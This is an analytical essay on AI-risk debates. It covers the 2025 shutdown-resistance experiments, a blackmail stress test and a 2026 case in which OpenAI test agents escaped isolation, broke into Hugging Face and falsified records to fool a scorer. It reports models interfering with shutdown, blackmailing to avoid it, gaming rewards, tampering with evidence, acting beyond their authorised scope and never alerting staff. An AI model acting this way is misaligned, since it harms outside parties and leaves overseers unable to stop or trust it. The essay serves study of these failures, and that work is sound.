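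The post's best argument, which concerns supervision, answers Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI cannot usefully be called more intelligent than people working with AI. The author replies that this is true by construction, because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the pair. In chess, Garry Kasparov argued for years after losing to the computer Deep Blue that a person and a machine together would beat the best machine. Since about 2013, according to the post, the person has added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted this about chess and attributed it to speed. But the author notes that predicting the shape of proteins is not a contest of speed, and that AI raised the accuracy of those predictions from about 40 to about 90 per cent.

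A human supervisor and an AI can together outperform any unaided person even if the supervisor contributes nothing. The experiment by Shi and colleagues suggested that AI advice can weaken a supervisor's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the supervisor adding something in the tasks where control matters, and their predictions about forecasting and persuasion do not cover most of those tasks.

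### Is a speculative risk one to ignore?

Alexander denies that nuclear war and AI catastrophe are different kinds of risk. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less and another quarter at 40 per cent or more. In both cases, he writes, an all-knowing observer would put the risk at 0 or 100 per cent, and everyone else has to decide without that knowledge. He compares the essay's argument to that of people who in early 2020 thought a COVID-19 pandemic too speculative to prepare for. The 2026 LessWrong post accepts the distinction for the sake of argument but places AI closer to nuclear war than to the asteroid.

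He is right that the kind of uncertainty does not determine how much to prepare. A 2 per cent chance of an asteroid strike justifies the same telescopes whether the figure reflects ignorance or randomness. But he admits that the essay never explicitly recommends ignoring speculative risks, and that this is his interpretation. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on such risks, build early warning systems and require reports of dangerous incidents. They object to acting on made-up probabilities with measures that would do harm if the fear were mistaken. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but would concentrate power and create single points of failure if AI turned out to be normal.

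### What would count against them

The *Guide* warns readers not to change their views because of announcements. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 was no reason to agree with them and that a new breakthrough would be no reason to disagree, because their argument is about deployment. They said in a footnote, however, that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors. According to the joint statement, the normal technology view will also have failed or stopped being useful if, within the next decade, developers build and deploy "strong AGI", meaning AI that learns, adapts and works with others at least as well as the best people. In late 2025 the three AI 2027 authors put their median dates for strong AGI at 2030, 2033 and 2035.

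Narayanan and Kapoor were also turning their testing project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early warning system that would show when agents had become capable enough to have large effects in the real world. They planned to finish a book on their framework in late 2026.

Some of the essay's details are out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that general AI methods had not come close to removing the need to write software products by hand. By 2026, according to the LessWrong post, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code had written about 90 per cent of its own code. This is not recursive self-improvement by itself, because people can still decide what to build and whether it works, but it is a step in the direction that Narayanan and Kapoor said would make them more likely to be wrong. The post also describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or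 soon to be. Narayanan and Kapoor had set a demanding test for persuasion in advance. They were not impressed by a study in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway.

There is now also evidence against a forecast that both sides shared. The joint statement said that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently. The 2026 post cites OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. The forecast could still be defended if people chose the problem and checked the proof, because the discovery would then arguably not be independent.

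The Hugging Face intrusion is relevant to the thesis's central claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they reached another company's systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a test that gives an agent access to the outside world is a kind of deployment, and that the principle of least privilege applies there too. That would preserve their argument about control, but if testing counts as deployment, much of the delay they rely on between invention and use disappears.

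## The 2025 experiments on whether models accept being shut down

Narayanan, Kapoor and their critics relied mostly on comparisons with other technologies when they argued about whether an AI system would work around its safeguards. The simplest safeguard is an off switch. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that some language models had interfered with an attempt to shut them down during a task. Some readers took this as a sign of a drive to keep running, while others thought the models had received two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. These explanations led to different predictions about what would happen if researchers reworded the instructions.

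### Palisade's experiment

Palisade gave each model a set of simple maths problems, which the model had to request one at a time. After the third problem, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model made its next request. The model could let the shutdown happen, or interfere with it and finish the set.

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade's own account from July 2025, reports that OpenAI's o3, then the company's most capable model, interfered with shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Interference became much rarer when Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". According to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*, the number of runs with interference then was 7 in 100 for o3, 12 for codex-mini (an OpenAI model for programming) and one for o4-mini (a smaller relative of o3). The models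 from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied in every run with the instruction, and Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus also complied without it.

Some commenters objected that the instructions conflicted, because a model that accepted the shutdown could not finish the problems. Palisade responded with four clearer wordings. One told the model to accept the shutdown even if it had not completed the task, and another made this a formal exception to the task. A third added "YOU MUST", and the strictest also said that accepting the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced interference, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often interfered. Codex-mini did so in 47 per cent of runs, even though it had been instructed to accept the shutdown with the task unfinished.

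That is about four times codex-mini's rate in the first announcement, despite the clearer instruction. Palisade had also made other changes to the set-up, and the one with the largest effect was moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. OpenAI trains its models to put developers' instructions above users', so this should have reduced interference. Palisade could not explain why it had the opposite effect. Because of these other changes, comparing the two figures gives little information about the effect of the wording alone.

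Palisade also asked the models to explain what they had done. They often cited the need to finish the task, which fits the explanation that the instructions conflicted, but their accounts were unreliable. In one run, a model reported following an instruction to override the shutdown when it had been told to do the opposite.

Palisade also made two changes that related more directly to survival. Replacing "allow yourself to be shut down" with "allow the machine to be shut down" reduced interference with shutdown by o3 but not by the other models. Warning a model that the computer held its only copy and that it would "never run again" substantially increased interference in every model tested. This is the best evidence in the experiment for a survival drive, though Palisade thought the models probably recognised the unrealistic warning as fiction. Palisade also suggested that a model might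 be imitating characters in its training data who try to avoid death.

A commenter on Palisade's post tested another explanation for the interference, that reasoning models may act as though their answers will be graded because developers train them on automatically graded problems. The commenter wrote a prompt that awarded points for the task until a shutdown notice arrived, and afterwards only for shutting down. Adding the "never run again" warning to this prompt did not noticeably increase interference, which suggests that any drive to survive was weak. The results for o4-mini and codex-mini are weaker evidence, because the commenter had used those models to adjust the prompt.

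### What Google DeepMind changed

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who study the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They rebuilt the test from Palisade's published transcripts and used a stricter measure. Palisade counted only successful interference, while their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, counted a model as compliant only if it immediately requested the next problem. Gemini received each set of instructions 1,000 times, and o3 and o4-mini received the last three sets 500 times each.

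| Instructions | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied | o3 and o4-mini complied |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no mention of a shutdown | 7% | not reported |
| The same, with advance notice that the model must accept a shutdown | 84% | not reported |
| Accepting the shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% | 100% |
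| Shut down only after submitting the answers | 100% | 100% |

Many of Gemini's responses in the other 93 per cent of runs were harmless, such as trying to submit its answers early or save its work, so it did not sabotage all of those runs.

The successful rewording put the shutdown above all other instructions and told the model to keep requesting problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda added the second instruction because Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the earlier failures were therefore mistakes about how to comply. Because the rewording made both changes at once, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

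When Gemini had advance notice and still did not comply, it also wrote in its reasoning about finishing the problems or not losing progress. In 89 per cent of these failures, it wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. Another copy of Gemini classified the reasoning, and people checked a sample.

One reader thought the original instructions were clear enough, since a student told to take a maths quiz, and to let go of the pen if somebody tried to take it, would hardly hide the pen. One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison. A player who hears that picking up the key will end the game early may assume that the real puzzle is to get the key without ending the game. This makes the behaviour easier to understand, but it is also a problem for anyone who relies on an off switch, because a real shutdown message can also look like part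 of a test.

### What the rewording could settle

If the models had a strong drive to keep running, they should have interfered with the shutdown whether or not the maths was finished, and most of all when they were about to be wiped. If they interfered because their instructions conflicted, they should have done so less often once the instructions ranked the shutdown above the task, and not at all once the task was over. The results fit the second explanation. When the shutdown came after the maths, all three models shut down every time, though a system that valued continued operation for its own sake would have had just as much reason to interfere.

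Rajamanoharan and Nanda's experiment is much weaker evidence against a slight preference for staying on. They raised the threat of being wiped only after stating explicitly which instruction took priority, and a clear instruction might outweigh a slight preference. Palisade gave its "never run again" warning without that clarification, and models interfered with shutdown more often. A slight preference could explain the increase, but so could a dramatic message that made the situation look more like a story or a puzzle.

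A perfect score in 1,000 runs also leaves room for rare failures. A model that failed on average once in every 1,000 runs would still have about a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 without a failure. By the usual statistical estimate, Gemini's true failure rate in this exact set-up is probably below 0.3 per cent. A rate near that limit might be too high for an agent that receives millions of tasks. Google DeepMind also warned that resistance could reappear in a modified version of the test.

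Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the original behaviour was better evidence of accident risk than of misalignment. They meant that an ambiguous instruction can cause harm that neither the user nor the model intended. This resembles the old warning about literal-minded machines, since the models kept to the stated task when the researchers wanted them to stop. It also suggests the ordinary engineering remedy of writing better instructions and testing them.

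*De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite*, a Romanian news article from Digi24, reports that the psychologist Peter J. Marshall compared the models with simpler machines such as a robot vacuum cleaner. The vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, and nobody takes this for a wish to live, because its designers built the behaviour in. The comparison is a good reason not to infer a survival instinct from behaviour that keeps a machine running. But nobody built interference with a shutdown into o3, and researchers had to run it to find out which of two instructions it would put first.

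### Palisade's larger study and the argument that remained

Palisade later extended the experiment to thirteen models. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 interfered with the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling them to accept the shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67 per cent when it was told to accept the shutdown even if this interrupted the task, and 2 per cent when it was told to put the shutdown above any other instruction.

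Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts some arguments for AI catastrophe, gives several reasons not to make too much of this. The models could not do serious harm in the experiment, it was one study of one kind of task, and most of the remaining resistance came from one model out of thirteen. He also cites the Google DeepMind result as a sign that still clearer instructions would help. That is plausible, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test Grok 4, the model that followed Palisade's instructions least reliably. His last two reasons also apply only when the models get the right instruction. Without it, the three most capable models nearly always interfered with shutdown.

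Palisade did not dispute the main finding. One of its researchers wrote that he and Nanda agreed that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete the task, and that Palisade had never claimed an overall survival motive. Its July post had treated survival as one hypothesis among others. The researcher also argued that finding a prompt that removes a behaviour proves little about its cause, because with enough searching people can probably find one for almost any behaviour. He thought the same was true of prompts that produce a behaviour, so it mattered that Palisade had found its result on about the second attempt.

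A critic raised the more important objection in the discussion under Google DeepMind's post, pointing out that interfering with a shutdown to finish a task is exactly the behaviour that people worried about AI had predicted. Stuart Russell's off-switch argument, for instance, does not assume a separate wish to survive. On this view, ruling out a survival drive does not remove the worry, because a system could work out in each new session that staying on helps with its task.

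One of the researchers answered that a goal supplied by the user is much less dangerous than one the model carries from task to task. Users who can supply a goal can also limit it, and it is easy to add a sentence that gives shutdown priority. The critic expected this to work only for behaviour that people had thought to forbid explicitly. He predicted that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would not have stopped the interference. The researcher agreed, but thought this was because the model would have misunderstood what the user intended in such a strange situation.

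That concession matters to anyone relying on better instructions, because the successful wording anticipated this exact conflict, and the owner of a real agent may not have thought of it. But Thorstad also has a point against the critic. Keeping itself running may help a system achieve one goal but conflict with others, such as doing what people want, so what it does depends on how much weight each goal has. In these experiments, a sentence or two in the instructions changed that balance almost completely for most of the models.

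### Anecdotes, controls and talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., July 2025), by twelve researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticises the evidence for AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. It compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, researchers took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded his own chimpanzee's sessions in full and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Much of the other signing looked almost random and continued until food arrived.

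Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has similar weaknesses. Much of it relies on striking anecdotes, lacks hypotheses, control conditions and criteria for what counts as scheming, and describes results in terms of what models want or understand. They do not claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future systems.

Some critics question experiments that tell a model both to answer as many questions as possible and to shut itself down. If the model wavers, a researcher can report that it tries to avoid shutdown. The critics argue that a model might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and then told that another was better, which nobody would call an existential risk.

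The dessert comparison suggests another control worth running. Google DeepMind's control removed the conflict between instructions. Giving models conflicting instructions unrelated to shutdown would test whether they treat shutdown differently from other interruptions. The comparison is less persuasive about the danger, because a person can send back the wrong dessert, but an agent that keeps working after an order to stop is a problem whatever the cause.

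Summerfield and colleagues also criticise an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 4 read invented emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. They object that the story closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure, so the result shows little about how often a model would do this in real use.

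A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers, including that one, welcomed most of the critique. He agreed that measuring how often a model tends to misbehave requires controls, because anyone can produce a tendency by asking for it. But he described the blackmail experiment as a stress test. If a company claims that its model always follows certain rules, a single violation refutes the claim, however contrived the story. He also said that Anthropic had been open about the artificial set-up.

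He rejected the objection to describing models in terms of beliefs and desires. Summerfield and colleagues had compared a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster reveals nothing about the actor's own personality. He replied that people who use an AI assistant deal mostly with the character being played, so that character's apparent beliefs and aims are what matter for safety. This is reasonable if researchers also say what they would expect to see if the description were true. Rajamanoharan and Nanda could test the claim that "the model wants to survive" because it led to such a prediction.

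The criticism had some influence. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) repeats the complaints about missing hypotheses and unrealistic experiments, and looks for real-world incidents instead of relying on laboratory stories.

### Tests with newer models

In February 2026 Palisade Research demonstrated resistance to shutdown in a physical robot controlled by a language model. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown again reduced resistance, but did not eliminate it in simulated trials. In April, Fortune (2026) described a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they had information about those models. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing human patterns from their training data, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". These explanations would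 need tests like those Google DeepMind ran on the maths problems, because the behaviour alone cannot establish a motive such as solidarity.

In October 2026, *ShutdownMod* presented a more systematic test, using a method for inserting shutdown requests into existing tests of AI agents and into records of real work. It covers seven models and three sets of tasks, which partly answers the objection that the evidence came from a single maths quiz. One set came from real conversations with software developers, and the tests built from it were harder to recognise as tests than those built from standard benchmarks.

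OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply in at most 0.3 per cent of cases in every setting. Qwen 3.8 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, failed in up to 11.7 per cent. Some agents continued even after verifying that the request came from someone with authority, and the reasons they gave included unfinished work. This resembles the task-completion explanation from 2025, although a model's stated reasons are no more reliable here than in Palisade's runs.

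Without a procedure for verifying requests, Qwen's rate rose to 47.5 per cent on one set of tasks. That is harder to interpret as resistance, because an agent that cannot tell who is asking may have good reason to carry on. *ShutdownMod* also reports the opposite failure. When researchers hid shutdown requests in the data that agents were working on, where anyone might have planted them, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases. An agent that obeys every message telling it to stop would score perfectly on Palisade's test, but anyone who could put text in front of it could switch it off.

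## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

During a routine test at OpenAI in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Palisade Research and Google DeepMind had to construct situations in which a model might work around an instruction, but this much larger case arose by accident.

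The two fullest accounts appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report on events from May to July. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concentrates on what the agents did and wrote between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, mostly by having AI read them.

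### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can hack. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a piece of secret data called the flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed-off computer environments that were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service that they all shared. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block dangerous hacking in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

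They had started misusing that service in May, during training. On 12 May an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating an improvised message board. By 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI had noticed.

In late June agents took control of the service itself. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and its message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the service down. OpenAI then discovered the takeover, replaced the service with a fresh copy, closed the gaps it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By OpenAI's own account, its incident-response leaders had not yet grasped the significance of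 the messages.

On the evening of 8 July an agent with an impossible task set up a new message board. Two days later another agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and shared them. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran their own commands inside Hugging Face's live systems, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

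Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July an alarm about OpenAI's own infrastructure led its staff to investigate, and they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored elsewhere. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already cancelled two while dealing with the attack. Willison (2026), a software developer, picks this as his favourite detail in the blog post *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, because it was how OpenAI found out that it was responsible. OpenAI made the discovery on 20 July and announced it the next day.

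### The scorer that the agents imagined

Within hours of setting up the new message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and wrongly inferred that the scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated.

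The agents therefore spent days trying to make it look as if they had obtained a stolen flag legitimately. Some tried to substitute easier versions of the programs they were supposed to hack, and others researched ways to falsify their records. The Hugging Face intrusion was part of the same effort. The agents went there to look for earlier runs of the test, or code that would show how the scorer worked.

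Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 mentioned learning about the scorer or gaining access to it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 per cent and solutions for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting in detail and warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

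OpenAI's report instead describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Most agents mentioned both aims, so the accounts are closer than they sound. But studying an examiner to learn what will fool them is closer to what alignment researchers worry about than stealing an answer key.

The case is also harder to classify than the 737 MAX crashes, which accurate information about the angle of attack would have prevented. If the agents had known how the scorer worked, they would still have cheated, but they would probably have submitted their flags on 9 July and had little reason to touch Hugging Face. Their mistake about the scorer therefore helps to explain the attack, but they were looking for a way to cheat because something was wrong with their aims.

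### Weak isolation and late detection

According to the AI Now Institute, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told an interviewer that basic engineering could have "perfectly prevented" the incident. Much of the record supports her. OpenAI wanted thousands of agents isolated from one another but connected them all to one service, and until July gave many of them the same credential for it. This ignored the principle of least privilege, one of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

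The word "perfectly" is harder to defend. The agents found several flaws in the shared service that neither OpenAI nor the company that makes it had known about, so a checklist of known faults would not have caught them. An engineer who expected unknown flaws would still have avoided making one service the barrier for everybody. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion and now wants several independent controls for each purpose, so that one failure is not enough to defeat the protection. But Rayo and colleagues found in aviation that backups can still fail together.

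The failure of detection partly fits Lisanne Bainbridge's account of automation. By late June, people had good information, including an alarm, a correct explanation of what had set it off, and sight of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several such signs. The staff on call could have stopped the run but did not see why they should. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. Those signals were less clear in June, however, because the people reading them had no example of agents cooperating to attack another company.

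Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, reports a related criticism from Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois. He said OpenAI had judged the risk once, at the start of the test, although a long-running agent can acquire new abilities. After each change, he argued, someone should reconsider which tools the agent may use and whether the task should continue. Human factors researchers ask something similar of any supervisor, who has to keep track of the machine's present state and not rely on its state when the shift began.

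Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about failures in complex systems, compares OpenAI's agents with aviation automation in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Surfing Complexity, 2026). He argues that automation makes a system harder for people to reason about, which matters most when the system gets into a state the automation cannot handle. His aviation examples are the 737 MAX and Air France 447, an Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The comparison works for the staff on call, who did not understand what they were looking at. It works less well for the agents, because they looked for other ways to reach their goal and MCAS, the 737 MAX software that pushed the nose down, did not.

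*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had already adapted to such cases a human factors method that traces an accident back from an individual's mistake to an organisation's practices. The adapted method looks for causes in how developers built and trained the system, in the circumstances it met, and in its own errors of reasoning. The Hugging Face case has all three: training that rewarded probing, a set of tasks that included impossible ones, and a mistaken belief about the scorer. Nearly any incident can be made to fit these categories, so the fit does not show that this one was ordinary.

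### Clear instructions and the wrong reward

In Norbert Wiener's stories, the machine obeys a faulty instruction, but the written instructions in ExploitGym were sound. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made clear that an agent should use only the specified weakness and that any other method would fail. The agents did not take this literally. If they had, they would have reported that their task was impossible.

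Wiener's warning fits the training better. OpenAI searched the records of its training runs and found that it had been rewarding the wrong thing. In one exercise, an agent that had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a post on a practice website a particular time stamp, but the page offered no way to set one. It gave itself control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. Both are specification gaming, and OpenAI reports that this kind of probing became more frequent during one of the training runs that produced the main model. It adds that the boundary is hard to draw because people often want an agent to find a clever shortcut.

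So people had put one purpose into the instructions and a slightly different one into the rewards, and the agents partly followed the second. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on OpenAI's review of its own records. The external investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

The difficulty of the tasks made things worse, because persistent agents that could not solve a task had more time to think of something else to do. Across many attempts, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

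Some readers of the investigators' report called for OpenAI to retire ExploitGym because of its impossible tasks. Removing those tasks would make the test safer, but it would help less with agents at work, where people often unknowingly ask for things that cannot be done.

OpenAI also reports a preliminary result that models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure in such tests when they ran with the instructions and software that surround its commercial products. As in the shutdown experiments, the instructions seem to have made a large difference. Even if the result holds, the lower rate still matters when tens of thousands of agents are running. A hundredth of 700 attackers is seven, and a single agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way in.

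### Cooperation and action beyond the task

The agents' cooperation had fewer precedents among earlier machines than any other part of the incident. They sent over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. The group developed rules about who owned a shared resource and who could veto a change to it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

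Some agents gave up their chances of passing. To learn about the scorer, the group needed agents to try things that might ruin their tasks or end their runs, so recruiters approached those with little time left. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that its sacrifice would "save hundreds". Another agent, which still had a very large budget, wrote "Sacrifice rational" and apparently agreed. These agents showed no strong drive to keep running. Their behaviour is closer to the explanation that Palisade Research and its critics settled on, a drive to complete the task, except that here the task had become partly the group's.

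OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it thinks this habit spread to situations where the tool was missing. Agents may also have treated messages on the board as instructions. Once the agents were cooperating, one agent's discovery became available to hundreds within minutes, and they took on work that no single agent could have finished. Most safety arguments about a fleet of machines don't account for this, because they assume that failures are independent or at worst share a cause such as a bad part. The agents coordinated quite well with one another but hardly at all with people, and coordination with people is what Woods had wanted designers to test.

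The other novelty is that many agents wrote that they were going beyond their task and continued. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's infrastructure). Another wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and continued the attack. The investigators found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the test, although they checked only between 10 and 30 records for this question.

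In the shutdown experiment, Gemini's reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Similar confusion cannot explain what OpenAI's agents did. Fortune (2026) wrote in late July that the AI "didn’t know it was hacking", but that was before the investigators had reported.

A few agents held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another used stolen access but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. When a third asked the group whether it could email a real researcher to request a dataset, the agent that had found the way into Hugging Face vetoed the idea as manipulation of a person.

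None of the agents told anybody at OpenAI. The investigators searched all the records and found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a person. Some wrote that it was not their job, and others wrote that they saw no way to do it. The second answer could point to a design flaw, and a button for reporting problems might help, but the agents that saw no way to alert a person did not look for a way.

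The most serious question for the automation analogy is whether the agents resisted correction. They changed their behaviour because they expected a check, which no autopilot does. At least a fifth of the agents in the records showed a clear interest in tampering with evidence of their actions, and about 7 per cent falsified some of it. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious trials of the technique. The agents' stated aim was to deceive the automatic scorer, and they rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. One agent that did so considered keeping a discovery off the message board in case others overused it and somebody fixed the flaw.

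This is better evidence than the alignment writers had in 2019, when Stuart Russell illustrated the point with a film. It still falls short of showing a machine that behaves well until its developers can no longer stop it. A student who hides notes from an examiner is deceiving the examiner, but isn't plotting to take over the school. The investigators also point out that they might not have seen the most successful tampering.

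### Rogue agents and misconfigured tests

OpenAI (2026) first presented the case as a "security incident during model evaluation". By late August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Anthropic described its own cases as the result of faulty set-up, disclosing on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had misconfigured (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

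Newspapers tended to call the agents "rogue". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further in his essay "The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations", describing agents that were "giddy with excitement" and "sacrificed themselves". Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objected that talk of a civilisation and a conspiracy distracts from the failures of people at OpenAI. She also warned that words such as "thinking" and "wanting" bring in assumptions about sentience that nobody has argued for. Khlaaf called the rogue story a "convenient framing" that let OpenAI avoid responsibility and make its models look extremely powerful at the same time.

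Some people had suspected a publicity stunt from the start. Willison (2026) linked on 23 July to a commentary on whether this was the first runaway AI agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". That suspicion is hard to sustain, because Hugging Face was already investigating a real intrusion before OpenAI came forward. Khlaaf's point does not depend on the incident being a stunt, since a company can benefit from the way people describe a real accident.

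In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar calls the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem, and would like accounts of it to read like a crash report. That is a sensible preference about style, but crash investigators also consider beliefs and intentions. The Strasbourg commission spent much of its effort working out which mode the crew thought they had selected. Investigators of AI agents have a written record of the agents' reasoning, which the commission lacked for the crew. That record may not reflect what caused an agent's behaviour, but leaving it out would not make the account more objective.

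The reports establish that some agents wrote that the attack was out of bounds and carried on, which the word "misconfigured" leaves out. They also establish the shared credential and the decision in June to let the run continue, which "rogue" leaves out. METR seems to want a vocabulary that covers both sets of facts. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has asked companies to log such incidents and to have the worst ones examined for the "motives" behind them and how training produced those motives. It had by then documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

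Alignment researchers mostly treated the case as a warning. Writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argued that people had long ago predicted in broad outline that capable agents would pursue a dull goal, cooperate, deceive, and disregard what the people who set the task wanted. The commenter admitted they had not foreseen details such as recruiters persuading others to sacrifice themselves. The prediction was largely accurate about how agents would treat a test. The larger prediction, that such agents will one day defeat the people in charge of them, remains untested, and in July Hugging Face managed to shut them out.

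### Disputed facts and disputed meanings

Few of the basic facts are in dispute, but the two reports differ on the agents' main motive and on how many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI counts the 22 per cent that no model has solved, while Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 to 40 per cent from the people who made the test. These figures measure different things, because a model may solve a task in a way the test's makers did not intend. The other disagreements are about interpretation, namely whether an agent that writes "out of scope" knows that it is doing wrong, and whether an agent that helps others to its own disadvantage should be called altruistic.

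People also dispute how far to trust the investigation. OpenAI set the investigation's dates, agreed the seven questions with the investigators and could remove confidential material. Six of the questions closely follow ones METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed. The investigators stand by their conclusions and say that, apart from cuts marked in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to them. Some LessWrong commenters refused to call the report independent on those terms, and one asked for the kind of access the NTSB has to a crash. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that a plainly deceptive act was deceptive.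 They could not rule out that it had misled them, though they saw no sign that it had.

Researchers could settle more with experiments than by reading the records further. They could vary the set-up, as Google DeepMind did with the shutdown test, and run it with only solvable tasks, with no way to exchange messages, or with an accurate description of the scorer. But the investigators had no access to the main model. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack.
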